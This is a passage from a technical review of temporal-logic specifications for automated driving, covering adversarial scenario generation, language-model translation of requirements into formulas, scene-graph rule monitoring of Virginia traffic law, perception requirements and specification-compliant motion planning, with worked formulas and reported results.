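The attacker has to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene, and this has to lead to a collision. The *observe* clause sets t₀, the onset of the attack, when the ego vehicle could first notice the braking. After a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, the ego vehicle has to stay behind the attacker without touching it. Other clauses require both vehicles to stay in the lane and on the road, away from other traffic.

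Suppose the attacker starts to brake hard at 1.0 seconds, which is the onset. The ego vehicle may then leave its seed path from 1.6 seconds. The system evaluates *brake* and *ego_clear* on different traces, because *brake* requires a collision after 2.4 seconds and *ego_clear* forbids any contact after 1.6, so no single trace could satisfy both. The ego vehicle stays on its seed path in the trace for *brake*, as if its driver never reacted, and responds in the trace for *ego_clear*. Together, the clauses mean that the attack would cause a crash if the ego vehicle did nothing, and that the ego vehicle avoids it.

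### Type check and repair

A type checker examines the language model's draft before anything runs. It requires that

- the formula uses known predicates and roles, and intervals that fit into the scene;
- each clause lists every role that it reads, and its owner is a role that the system may change;
- no clause of the ego vehicle reads the attacker before the onset;
- there is an attack clause, and the seed doesn't already satisfy it;
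- speeds and accelerations are physically possible.

For example, the checker rejects □[0,5] (box_sep(ego, att) > 0.05), or "never touch the attacker", as an ego clause because it would let the ego vehicle adapt to an attack that hasn't begun. The checker accepts the clause if the interval starts at t₀+0.6.

The checker sends each error back to the language model, which has up to three rounds to repair the draft. In tests with six language models, the checker rejected 111 of 698 first drafts. Repair raised the number of valid scenarios from these rejected drafts from three to 15, but most of the repaired drafts still failed later.

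### From clauses to vehicle paths

A compiler turns the specification into an optimisation problem for each role: find the path that deviates least from the seed while every clause of that role has a robustness of at least zero. The solver works in a fixed order:

1. It changes the attacker's path while the ego vehicle stays on its seed path.
2. It computes the onset, and rejects the scene if there is none.
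3. It changes the ego vehicle's path from 0.6 seconds after the onset, with the attacker's path fixed.
4. A monitor evaluates every clause exactly and accepts or rejects the result.

The solver improves a path in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a penalty. If r is the robustness of a clause in normalised units, the clause's penalty is max(0, 0.1 − r)², which is zero once the clause holds with a margin of 0.1. The penalty uses a smoothed version of robustness because the exact value depends only on the single worst moment and gives the solver little information about the others. The smoothed value is never higher than the exact one, so a clause that passes with the smoothed value also passes the monitor.

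After 300 steps, the solver multiplies the weights of any failed clauses by four and tries again, for up to four rounds. If clauses still fail, it restarts from a set of standard manoeuvres.

### Measured results

Zeng and colleagues compared methods on 400 cases of cut-ins and lead-vehicle braking. Separate programs checked whether each result contained a real threat that the ego vehicle could avoid. They used ready-made specifications for their own method rather than having a language model draft new ones.

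| Method | Valid scenarios |
|---|---|
| Role-typed specifications | 71% |
| The same, with both vehicles solved together | 66% |
| The same, with clauses free to move either vehicle | 1% |
| Hand-written weighted objective, tuned for each scenario type | 57% |

Ownership matters far more than the order of solving. But when the solver handled both vehicles together, the attacker hit the ego vehicle, which did not react, in 41% of the cut-ins, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

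The monitor accepted 204 results, and the separate judges agreed with all but one. It also rejected 81 results that the judges considered valid. Acceptance is therefore reliable evidence that a scenario is usable, but rejection is much weaker evidence that it is unusable.

The braking scenarios were milder than one would expect from the formula. The solver makes the smallest change that satisfies the clauses, so it produced the gentlest braking that still led to a collision, late in the scene. The ego vehicle could avoid that collision with a median deceleration of 0.5 m/s². Zeng and colleagues then required scenarios in which the ego vehicle would have to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the attacker in time, calculated with a two-metre safety margin. The median deceleration needed to avoid a collision rose to 2 m/s², and the number of valid scenarios in 100 cases fell from 73 to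 64. On those 64 cases, a learned planner failed 42% of the time, compared with 13% on the milder versions.

Specifications drafted by language models did much worse than the ready-made ones. Of 698 attempts, 152 produced a valid scenario, compared with 100 when the models wrote optimisation code instead. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best rate, 14 of 42. The comparison that Zeng and colleagues chose in advance showed a difference of only four percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +14, so the advantage over code is uncertain.

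In 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached the solver, the solver couldn't satisfy a clause about the road. Typically, the draft required a vehicle from a side street to be on the *ego vehicle's* road from the start. Such a clause passes the type checker, but a vehicle still in the side street can't satisfy it.

### Translating sentences into formulas

Language models are now the most common way to translate natural language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). They usually produce well-formed formulas, which a computer can read. In the best configuration that *LTLGuard* (2026) reports for Mistral-Nemo-12B, a small open model, 92.8% of the formulas were well-formed, but only 67.1% had the right meaning.

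STL adds numbers, and with them more ways to go wrong. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give the example

◇[0,1800] ((*altitude* > 3048) ∧ (*speed* ≥ 102.89))

for a requirement that mentions half an hour, 10,000 feet and 200 knots. A translator that leaves any of these in its original unit produces a well-formed formula about a different flight. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small model to leave such conversions to a calculator. When people checked 100 of its English translations, 53 were right, the same number as for Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model. An automatic comparison with reference formulas had given Claude only 26%, because it marks down correct formulas that are written differently.

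Some sentences have more than one correct translation. Fushimi and colleagues discuss "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The avoidance may apply only to C or to the whole task:

- ◇[0,10] B ∨ (◇[0,10] C ∧ □[0,10] ¬A)
- ◇[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ □[0,10] ¬A

Only the top formula allows a vehicle to drive through A on its way to B. Fushimi and colleagues' program uses a grammar to list every reading and lets the user choose. On five ambiguous sentences it found all 14 readings that the researchers had identified by hand, while ChatGPT found 11. One of these sentences asks for B within 10 seconds and then C within another 15, "while avoiding A". One of ChatGPT's formulas for it was

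◇[0,10] (B ∧ ◇[0,15] (C ∧ □[0,15] ¬A))

Here the vehicle has to avoid A only once it has reached C, so it may drive through A to get there. Five sentences are too few for a general comparison, and ChatGPT might have done better with a different prompt.

A translation can also attach an interval to the wrong operator. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a translation of the form □[3,12] (p → q) where the reference was □(p → □[3,12] q). Let p mean "a car cuts in" and q "the gap is safe". The reference requires a safe gap from 3 to 12 seconds after every cut-in. The translation covers only cut-ins that happen between 3 and 12 seconds into the drive, and requires a safe gap at the moment of the cut-in.

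With twenty examples in its prompt, GPT-5.2 got between 42% and 55% of the STL translations wrong, depending on their difficulty. A small model trained for this benchmark got about 2% wrong, so a model can learn the task when the test sentences resemble its training data. Part of the error comes from the benchmark, which contains 114 sentences with conflicting reference formulas.

Asking the model several times is of limited help, because 37.5% of the STL translations were wrong even when all the answers agreed. Wang and colleagues therefore combine agreement with back-translation, in which a language model turns the formula back into English and a second model compares the result with the original sentence. Their system withholds translations that look unreliable. With a limit of 10% on wrong formulas, it accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. That 10% is a share of all sentences, including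 those without an accepted translation, so if the system reaches the limit, more than a quarter of the formulas it accepts are wrong.

### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

A parser checks a formula against a grammar, and a monitor checks a trace against the formula, but neither checks whether the formula matches what the writer meant. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that language models often reversed the implication in one requirement. For the rule "overtake only if the lane is clear", the correct form is *overtake* → *clear*. The reverse, *clear* → *overtake*, requires the vehicle to overtake whenever the lane is clear and allows it to overtake into oncoming traffic.

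People who know the logic well make such mistakes too. In Reimann and colleagues' definitions, *aheadOf*(SV, POV) means that the *other* vehicle is ahead, and *fasterThan*(SV, POV) means that the other vehicle is faster, so anyone who reads the names as English sentences will put the arguments in the wrong order.

Their deceleration formula also contains an alternative that has no effect. Its initial condition allows the other vehicle to start in the ego vehicle's lane or a neighbouring one. But another part of the formula requires the other vehicle to be in the ego vehicle's lane until danger arises, and *initSafe* rules out danger at the start. A vehicle that is only in the neighbouring lane at the start can therefore never match. The acceleration formula has the same problem.

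One way to find such errors is to generate example signals that satisfy a formula. Reimann and colleagues did this with a program called STL Debugger. For an early definition of *danger*, it produced two vehicles too far apart to interact, which led the researchers to the RSS distance.

The program can also compare two versions of a formula by searching for a signal that satisfies one but not the other. For the misplaced interval, one such signal is a drive in which the only cut-in happens after 20 seconds and the gap is still too small five seconds later. An engineer who sees that drive can decide which formula is right without reading either.

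## Formulas over scene graphs and the tests made from them

In STL, someone has to compute each measured quantity before a formula can use it. A scene graph describes a scene more generally, and a program can look up many different propositions in it. Its nodes are objects, such as vehicles, lanes and intersections, and its edges are relations between them, labelled *left*, *behind*, *aheadOf*, *isIn* and so on. The edges are directed. An *aheadOf* edge from the ego vehicle to a bike means that the bike is ahead of the ego vehicle. Nodes can also have attributes, such as the colour of a traffic light.

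### Sets of objects as propositions

*Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) presents SceneFlow, a language that builds atomic propositions from sets of nodes and joins them with LTL on finite traces. In SceneFlow, S.r is the set of all nodes that an edge labelled r reaches from some node in the set S. A formula can combine such sets with union (∪) and intersection (∩), then compare the size of the result with a number. This comparison is true or false, so it can serve as an atomic proposition. STADA, the test generator of Saha and colleagues, uses the same language.

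Suppose a scene graph contains these edges:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| ego | aheadOf | bike 1, van |
| ego | behind | bike 2 |
| ego | isIn | lane 1 |
| lane 1 | isIn | road 1 |
| road 1 | isIn | intersection 1 |

The proposition *behind_bike* is ego.aheadOf ∩ Bike ≠ ∅, where ∅ is the empty set. Its evaluation goes like this:

1. ego.aheadOf is {bike 1, van}.
2. Bike, the set of all bikes in the scene, is {bike 1, bike 2}.
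3. The intersection is {bike 1}, which isn't empty, so the proposition is true.

Queries can also follow several edges in a row. For example, ego.isIn.isIn.isIn leads from the ego vehicle to its lane, the road and then intersection 1, so the ego vehicle is at that intersection.

If *in_front_bike* is defined in the same way, as ego.behind ∩ Bike ≠ ∅, bike 2 makes it true in the same scene. A rule that uses these two propositions to detect overtaking can therefore report an overtaking that didn't happen. Suppose the ego vehicle follows bike 1 for the whole drive, and bike 2 turns in behind the ego vehicle from a side street. Then *behind_bike* is true at the start and *in_front_bike* is true later, although the ego vehicle has overtaken nobody.

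### Following one object through time

SceneFlow solves this problem with symbolic entities, which are variables that stand for the same object throughout a trace. A formula with a symbolic entity must be true for every object that could take its place. In the overtaking rule, the bike behind the ego vehicle at the end must therefore be the same bike that was ahead of it at the start.

Woodlief and colleagues illustrate the idea with a law against following another vehicle too closely. In simplified form, the rule is that the ego vehicle must not be too close to the same vehicle at two consecutive steps:

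□¬(*tooCloseTo*(e) ∧ ○*tooCloseTo*(e))

The ego vehicle is too close to a van at step 1. It then changes lanes and is too close to a car at step 2.

| e | Too close at step 1 | Too close at step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| van | true | false | No violation |
| car | false | true | Depends on step 3 |

A proposition for "too close to some vehicle" would be true at both steps, and a monitor would wrongly report a violation.

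Symbolic entities require a lot of extra computation, because the monitor has to track each possible choice of objects separately. For a rule with three symbolic entities, a direct implementation would have needed about 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰ copies of the rule's automaton on the recordings in the study. Woodlief and colleagues reduced this to about 10⁸, mainly by choosing an object only when the choice affects the result. With all rules running in parallel, the monitor processed 99.6% of frames in under half a second, and the slowest frame took 13.5 seconds. Processing time depends on the number of objects in the scene, so busy intersections are the hardest case.

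### Virginia's driving code

The chapter of Virginia's driving code on the regulation of traffic has 207 sections, of which 114 apply to autonomous vehicles. Most of the others cover administration or rules for human drivers, such as limits on working hours. An earlier language for scene graphs could fully express 87 of the 114. SceneFlow can also express another 23, which require following particular objects through time, for a total of 110. The remaining four, including the ban on reckless driving, are too vague to formalise.

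The count holds only if the scene graph already contains the necessary relations. The law against following too closely depends on what is "reasonable and prudent". SceneFlow represents this judgement as an edge labelled "too close", so whoever builds the graph has to decide when to draw that edge.

Here is the rule that a vehicle at a stop sign must yield to one that arrived first. The entities are the first vehicle e₁, the second vehicle e₂ and the intersection j:

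(*at*(e₁, j) ∧ ¬*at*(e₂, j) ∧ *hasStop*(e₂) ∧ ○(*at*(e₁, j) ∧ *at*(e₂, j))) → ○○((*at*(e₂, j) ∧ ¬*inside*(e₂, j)) U ¬*at*(e₁, j))

The precondition is true at the moment when e₂ arrives and e₁ is already there. From the next step, e₂ must wait at the intersection without driving fully into it until e₁ has left.

If e₁ breaks down and never leaves, the until formula is false on the finite trace, even if e₂ keeps waiting. The monitor doesn't report a violation by e₂, however, because it reports one only when no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule. In effect, it treats "until" as weak until.

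### From a precondition to a simulation

STADA starts from a rule's precondition and tries to create drives in which it becomes true. One of Saha and colleagues' examples describes a car passing the ego vehicle:

|ego.left ∪ ego.behind| > 0 ∧ ◇(|ego.aheadOf ∩ Car| > 0)

At first there is something to the left of the ego vehicle or behind it, and at some point there is a car ahead. STADA turns such a formula into tests as follows:

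1. **Split the precondition into cases.** "φ or ψ" becomes three cases that exclude each other: only φ, only ψ, or both.
2. **Build relational graphs.** STADA begins with the ego vehicle, adds objects up to a limit set by the user, and tries every way of drawing the edges. Each edge has a relation and a time, such as "initially", "next" or "eventually". With one other car, the example needs an initial *left* edge, an initial *behind* edge or both, and an *aheadOf* edge marked "eventually". STADA discards contradictory graphs and duplicates.
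3. **Generate initial scenes.** Scenic, a programming language for driving scenes, places the vehicles on a map. An initial *near* edge, for example, becomes a requirement that the distance be between 10 and 16 metres.
4. **Generate paths.** STADA chooses an end point for each vehicle that fits the later edges. It then finds several short routes and picks ones that differ as much as possible.
5. **Simulate.** The driving agent under test controls the ego vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator. The other vehicles slow down when they are ahead of the ego vehicle and speed up when they are behind it, because most traffic rules apply only to vehicles near each other.
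6. **Evaluate the trace.** A program records a scene graph for each frame and checks which cases of the precondition came true.

HSTL's model checkers choose every vehicle's position themselves. STADA can give the driving agent a route, but can't make the agent follow it.

### Which preconditions came true

Saha and colleagues tested eight specifications from Virginia's code on two driving agents, InterFuser and TransFuser++. The specifications produced 20 relational graphs. Each graph had two initial scenes, and each scene had two sets of paths, for a total of 80 simulations per agent.

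The best of the three baselines filled the road with random traffic, using ten times as many other vehicles as STADA. These are the results for TransFuser++:

| Precondition | Possible cases | STADA | Random traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle reaches the intersection first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both vehicles arrive in the same frame | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same rule with "eventually" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
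| An emergency vehicle is at the intersection when the ego vehicle arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The ego vehicle starts following a moving vehicle too closely | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The same with an emergency vehicle | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The ego vehicle overtakes a bicycle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The ego vehicle overtakes through the opposing lane | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The ego vehicle drives through an intersection into a lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |
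| **Total** | **15** | **12** | **5** |

The totals for InterFuser were the same. On average, STADA needed only 10 to 12 simulations to overtake the baseline's final coverage.

The 15 cases include two forms of one right-of-way rule, the original and a relaxed form that Saha and colleagues added after the original failed. Without the relaxed form, STADA still covered far more cases than random traffic, 11 of 14 compared with 5 of 14.

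In another baseline, a language model wrote Scenic programs from descriptions of the rules. Only three of its eight programs compiled. But the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and had one attempt per rule, so the result is weak evidence about current language models.

STADA also ran simulations for impossible cases. To start following too closely, the ego vehicle must go from a frame in which "too close", "same lane" and "behind" are not all true to one in which they are. There are 2³ − 1 = 7 starting combinations, but only four are physically possible. Each of the two following rules had three impossible combinations, and each combination was simulated four times, so 24 of the 80 simulations had an unreachable target.

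### "Next" at 20 frames a second

Virginia's right-of-way rule requires the vehicle on the left to yield when two vehicles reach an intersection "at approximately the same time". In the formula, both vehicles are away from the intersection in one frame and at it in the next. CARLA ran at 20 frames a second, so the vehicles had to arrive within the same twentieth of a second, which no method achieved.

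Saha and colleagues therefore replaced "next" with "eventually". STADA then covered the precondition with both agents. The shortest change from both vehicles being absent to both being present took three frames (0.15 seconds) for TransFuser++ and eight (0.4 seconds) for InterFuser.

The original formula was too strict for both the law and the tests, and its meaning changes with the frame rate. Woodlief and colleagues monitored driving agents with settings from an earlier experiment, which recorded two scene graphs a second. At that rate, the same "next" allows up to half a second, which is much closer to what the law means.

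"Eventually" has the opposite problem, because it sets no time limit. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches the intersection ten seconds before a vehicle on its right and is still waiting when that vehicle arrives. The relaxed precondition is true, so the ego vehicle would have to yield even though it arrived first. STL's ◇[0,0.5] would be a better choice, and at least one simulation with each agent would have satisfied it.

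Overtaking through the opposing lane failed for a different reason: the agents tended not to overtake. STADA planned routes across that lane, but neither agent had been trained on this manoeuvre. Trying more starting positions is unlikely to help if the agent does not pass. The bicycle was easier to pass because the ego vehicle could stay in its lane.

### Covering a rule and obeying it

The 12 covered cases show that STADA can create situations in which the rules apply. Coverage measures only whether the preconditions were met, so a collision afterwards wouldn't lower it. Saha and colleagues report no results for the postconditions, so the paper doesn't show whether the agents obeyed the rules.

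Woodlief and colleagues did check complete rules. They monitored three driving agents in 30 simulated test drives and found 34 failures to yield to a vehicle that had arrived at an intersection first. InterFuser had 4 failures, and the other two agents had 14 and 16. The monitor records which vehicles each violation involves, so entering ahead of three waiting cars may count as three failures.

The wording of a precondition can also cause a rule to miss the worst failures. STADA's bicycle rule has the precondition *behind* ∧ *safe* ∧ ◇*ahead*. If the ego vehicle hits the cyclist halfway through the manoeuvre and stops, it never gets ahead, so the precondition is false and the drive complies with the rule.

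The version in *Scene Flow Specifications* avoids this. In simplified form, its precondition is

*behind* ∧ *safe* ∧ ◇(*ahead* ∨ ¬*safe*)

The condition becomes true as soon as the ego vehicle either completes the manoeuvre or gets too close. The collision therefore counts as a violation. So does driving too close behind a cyclist without trying to pass, which is unsafe but isn't an overtaking error.

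The monitor's results also depend on how the scene graph defines its terms. In one CARLA scenario, the monitor reported three vehicles for not waiting their turn. They had stopped several metres before the stop line, so they didn't count as being "at the intersection" and lost their place in the order.

### When the graph doesn't match the road

Saha et al. and Woodlief et al. took their scene graphs directly from the simulator, which has the exact position and identity of every object. A vehicle on a real road has to build the graph from sensor data, and errors in the graph can make a formula evaluate as true when it is false of the actual scene.

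Ramdhan and colleagues, who search recorded drives for cut-ins and other scenarios, encountered several such errors. They began with RoadScene2Vec, an open-source program that builds scene graphs from camera images. It assumes that every road has three lanes and that the ego vehicle is in the middle one. On a country road with one lane in each direction, a formula for "there is a lane to the right" would be true even if there were only a ditch on that side. The program would place an oncoming car in the "left lane", and because its spatial relations ignore heading, the car would be indistinguishable from one travelling in the same direction as the ego vehicle.

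The program also estimates distances as if the camera never tilted. When the ego vehicle drives over a bump, the estimated positions of other vehicles shift, and so do the lanes they seem to occupy.

Object identity is even more important for temporal formulas. RoadScene2Vec gives objects new labels in each frame. If a vehicle that cuts in is labelled "car 3" before the lane change and "car 5" afterwards, no single object satisfies every part of the cut-in formula, and the search misses the manoeuvre.

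Ramdhan and colleagues added detailed maps, the position data supplied with the recordings, and a tracking program to keep the labels consistent. They tested the result on 850 drives of 15 seconds each and traced most of the remaining errors to tracking.

SceneFlow requires every object to stay in the graph once the sensors have detected it, so that a rule can still refer to a vehicle hidden behind a truck. The designer has to decide which facts about a hidden object remain valid. The designer can reasonably assume that two lanes still merge when they are out of the ego vehicle's view, but a traffic light may have changed.

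### Requirements on the perception system

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses formulas to test the perception system itself. A 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, involving an Uber test vehicle partly motivated the work. The vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian, but its perception system kept reclassifying the pedestrian and so couldn't predict their path.

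Their Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) describes a sequence of frames. In each frame, every detected object has an identifier, a class, a probability that the class is correct, and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object in the image. One requirement is that an object must receive a class within a second of being detected and keep it from then on. The second half is

□∀a@x (C(a) > 0 → □∀b ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ b = a) → C(b) = C(a)))

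The part ∀a@x goes through every object a in the current frame and stores that frame as x, much as HSTL's ↓ stores a place. C(a) is the object's class in frame x, with 0 for "not classified", and F − x is the number of frames since frame x. The formula means that whenever an object with the same identifier appears in a later frame, it must have the same class.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues evaluate the requirement on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. Object 2 has these values:

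| Frame | Time in seconds | Class | Probability | Left and right edges of the box, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479 to 690 |
| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493 to 699 |
| 2 | 0.08 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511 to 724 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493 to 705 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551 to 658 |
| 5 | 0.20 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506 to 695 |

At frame 0, a can be object 2, whose class is "cyclist". At frame 2, the object with the same identifier is a pedestrian, so the formula is false.

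The table contains two different errors. In frame 2 the box has hardly moved, so the classifier has probably given the same cyclist a different label. In frame 4 the box is only half as wide and closely matches the previous frame's box for object 3, a pedestrian, so the identifiers are probably mixed up. The formula treats both errors alike because it relies on the identifiers being correct.

To do without reliable identifiers, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest treating two objects as the same if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. This wouldn't work for the requirement above, because an object whose class changed from cyclist to pedestrian would no longer count as the same object, and the formula could never detect the change.

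STPL can also compare the areas of boxes. Another requirement checks that the camera records often enough by requiring each detected car's box to overlap its original position by at least 10% over the next three frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the six frames satisfy the formula. The frames do satisfy the English requirement, but the printed formula leaves out the restriction to cars. Object 3, a pedestrian, moves from pixels 522–632 in frame 0 to 877–972 in frame 1, so its boxes don't overlap and the printed formula is false.

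Some requirements can reveal errors without a correct answer to compare against. For instance, if the system confidently detects an object away from the edges of the image and the object vanishes in the next frame, another object should be hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this requirement to check KITTI's labels for hidden objects and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 recordings.

Such checks can't find consistent errors. A system that classifies a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame satisfies the class requirement. So does one that never detects the cyclist, because the formula only covers detected objects.

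### Later work on perception

*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) adapts the spatial part of this approach to searching recordings. A regular expression normally describes a pattern in text, such as "one or more digits followed by a letter". Here it describes a pattern in a sequence of frames, such as one or more frames in which a pedestrian's box overlaps a car's, followed by one without the pedestrian. Woodlief and colleagues criticise an earlier version for using only flat boxes, which are larger than the objects inside them and give imprecise depth information.

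*Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) expresses the requirement as a graph. A monitor compares this graph with the scene graph of the current traffic and reports whether the required arrangement is present. According to the paper, a more suitable comparison method is needed before vehicles use this approach while driving.

Most logics for perception depend on the object labels, confidence values and identifiers that a perception system produces, as *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) points out. Embedding Temporal Logic, from *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, does not use them. To define the proposition "near the obstacle", an engineer supplies example images. A pretrained neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The proposition is true when the embedding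 of the current camera image is close enough to those of the examples, and temporal operators combine such propositions as usual. This avoids mixed-up identifiers, but the truth of "near the obstacle" now depends on the network, the choice of examples and the threshold for "close enough".

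## Planning and scoring a controller's driving

A monitor can reject a planned path that breaks a traffic rule, but it doesn't supply a better one, so the planner has to guess again. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich reversed the order. Their program first computes where the vehicle could be at each moment without breaking the rules, and the planner then searches only there. Irani Liu and Althoff (2021), in *Computing Specification-Compliant Reachable Sets for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*, demonstrate this on a manoeuvre in which the ego vehicle follows vehicle A, passes it, and merges behind vehicle B. The specification has four parts, joined by "and":

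- □[0,15] (*behind*(A) ∧ *aligned*(A))
- □[16,38] (*in*(2) ∨ *in*(4))
- □[39,45] (*ahead*(A) ∧ *behind*(B) ∧ *in*(3))
- □*admissibleBraking*

The intervals count steps of 0.1 seconds, and the numbers 2, 3 and 4 stand for *lanelets*, which are sections of a lane. For the first 1.5 seconds, the ego vehicle must stay directly behind A. It then moves out into lanelet 2 or 4, and from 3.9 seconds it must be between A and B in lanelet 3. The last line forbids braking harder than 2 m/s² unless the situation justifies it.

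### Where the ego vehicle can be

The program represents the ego vehicle by its position and speed along and across the road. The vehicle starts at 12 m/s and can accelerate by at most 2 m/s². If it also brakes by at most 2 m/s², then after 1.5 seconds it is between 15.75 and 20.25 metres further on, at a speed between 9 and 15 m/s. Some combinations of position and speed are impossible. For example, the vehicle covers 20.25 metres only if it accelerates at the full 2 m/s² throughout, and then its speed is 15 m/s. The program therefore stores the possible pairs as polygons.

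At each step it does the following:

1. It moves every polygon forward by one step, using all permitted accelerations.
2. It splits the result wherever a predicate changes its truth value. If a region extends past A's rear bumper, for example, the program separates the part behind A from the part beside it. It also removes positions that other vehicles occupy.
3. It labels each part with the predicates that are true there.
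4. It discards every part whose labels break the formula. At step 10, only the region directly behind A remains.
5. It merges parts with the same position labels, to keep their number small.

At least one region remained at step 45, and a planner found a trajectory inside the remaining regions. When Irani Liu and Althoff changed *behind*(B) to *ahead*(B), no region remained, so the program could reject the specification before any planning. The original computation took 0.93 seconds with the road divided into 1 m × 1 m cells and 0.32 seconds with 2 m × 2 m cells.

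The program treats the vehicle as a point that can accelerate along and across the road independently, which no real car can do. The limits on speed and acceleration are loose enough that the regions contain everything a real car could do, and somewhat more. An empty result therefore proves that no drive satisfies the formula, provided the other vehicles move as predicted, but a non-empty result doesn't prove that such a drive exists.

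### From a formula to an automaton

Every part of the merging specification refers to fixed steps, so the program can check each step separately. To check a rule such as "pass A at some point, then merge", the program must record what has already happened. *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023) keeps this record with an automaton that reads a trace one step at a time.

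They start from metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to LTL's operators, as STL does, but keeps propositions that are simply true or false. It also has operators for the past, such as "once". The conversion has three stages:

1. Since the steps have a fixed length, "next" can replace the intervals. ◇[0,2] *p* becomes *p* ∨ ○*p* ∨ ○○*p*.
2. Rewriting rules remove the past operators. "Next" and "previous" cancel each other out, for instance.
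3. A tool called Spot turns the resulting LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. Such automata read infinite traces, so the program extends each finite trace with an endlessly repeated extra state marked "dead".

Here is an untimed version of the manoeuvre:

*follow* U (*pass* U □*merged*)

*Follow* means that the ego vehicle is behind A in the same lane, *pass* that it is in the neighbouring lane, and *merged* that it is between A and B. Exactly one of them is true at each step. Leaving out the technical "dead" state, the automaton has three states:

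| Automaton state | Reads *follow* | Reads *pass* | Reads *merged* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following (start) | Stays | Goes to "passing" | Goes to "done" |
| Passing | Gets stuck | Stays | Goes to "done" |
| Done | Gets stuck | Gets stuck | Stays |

A trace satisfies the formula if the automaton never gets stuck and ends in "done". The automaton allows a jump from *follow* straight to *merged*, which no car can make. The reachable regions exclude that jump, because no region behind A leads to one in front of A within a single step.

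### Driving corridors

The program groups connected regions that have the same labels, then links each group to the groups the vehicle can reach one step later. A path through these links is a *driving corridor*, a sequence of regions that allows many slightly different trajectories.

Suppose there is one region of each kind at every step. From *follow*, the ego vehicle can keep following or pull out. From *pass*, it can stay there, drop back or merge. From *merged*, it can stay or pull out again. Starting from *follow*, there are 12 corridors over three steps, and three of them satisfy the formula:

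- *follow*, *follow*, *pass*, *merged*
- *follow*, *pass*, *pass*, *merged*
- *follow*, *pass*, *merged*, *merged*

The program finds them without listing all 12. It forms the *product* of the road model and the automaton, in which each state is a pair such as "in the *pass* region at step 2, with the automaton in 'passing'". Every path through the product that ends in an accepting state is a corridor that satisfies the formula.

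From these corridors, the program selects the one with the best total score for area, speed, distance covered and closeness to the planned route. An ordinary motion planner then computes a trajectory within the position and speed limits of the corridor's regions. If it finds none, the program tries the next-best corridor. Tulcan and colleagues propose a similar link between planning and control for HSTL, but with grid cells instead of regions of position and speed.

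### Tests on CommonRoad

Irani Liu and Althoff tested the method on CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios, with a planning horizon of three seconds. In one scenario, a vehicle is about to join a motorway from a ramp. If the ego vehicle is behind this vehicle, a German traffic rule forbids it to move into the right lane:

□((*main*(SV) ∧ *behind*(SV, POV) ∧ *ramp*(POV) ∧ ◇*main*(POV)) → (*right*(SV) ∨ □¬*right*(SV)))

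If the ego vehicle is on the main carriageway behind a vehicle on the ramp, and that vehicle later enters the carriageway, the ego vehicle must either already be in the right lane or stay out of it.

The comparison method, known as the reactive planner, generates thousands of candidate trajectories and checks each one. Irani Liu and Althoff ran it alone, with samples drawn from the corridor, and with the further condition that the whole trajectory stays inside the corridor. These are the numbers of drivable trajectories that satisfied the specification:

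| Requirement besides the traffic rule | Planner alone | Samples from the corridor | Whole trajectory in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,232 of 3,839 | 4,031 of 4,031 | 64 of 64 |
| Reach lanelet 2 within 3 seconds | 968 of 3,839 | 3,418 of 4,031 | 62 of 62 |
| Be in lanelet 2 at some point between 1 and 2.4 seconds | 18 of 3,839 | 1,021 of 4,031 | 62 of 62 |

For the two easier tasks, the planner found its first compliant trajectory sooner without corridors, because computing them takes time. For the hardest task, its median time without them rose almost a hundredfold, while the time with corridors hardly changed.

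RRT* was the comparison method at an intersection where the ego vehicle had to give way. It builds a tree of randomly chosen positions until one branch is a suitable trajectory. In 50 runs, it typically needed far fewer positions when it searched only inside the corridor.

The computation also gets faster as the situation gets more dangerous, because fewer regions remain. In a scene crowded with vehicles and cyclists, it took 140 milliseconds at a starting speed of 4.7 m/s and 4 milliseconds at 14.6 m/s, a speed at which a collision was unavoidable. Across more than 50 randomly chosen scenarios, three quarters of the computations finished within 250 milliseconds.

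An earlier method by Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll uses a monitor to check each possible path separately. On a road with three lanes and six other vehicles, its graph contained about 250 billion paths. The effort for the product grows only in proportion to the number of regions, which was about 180.

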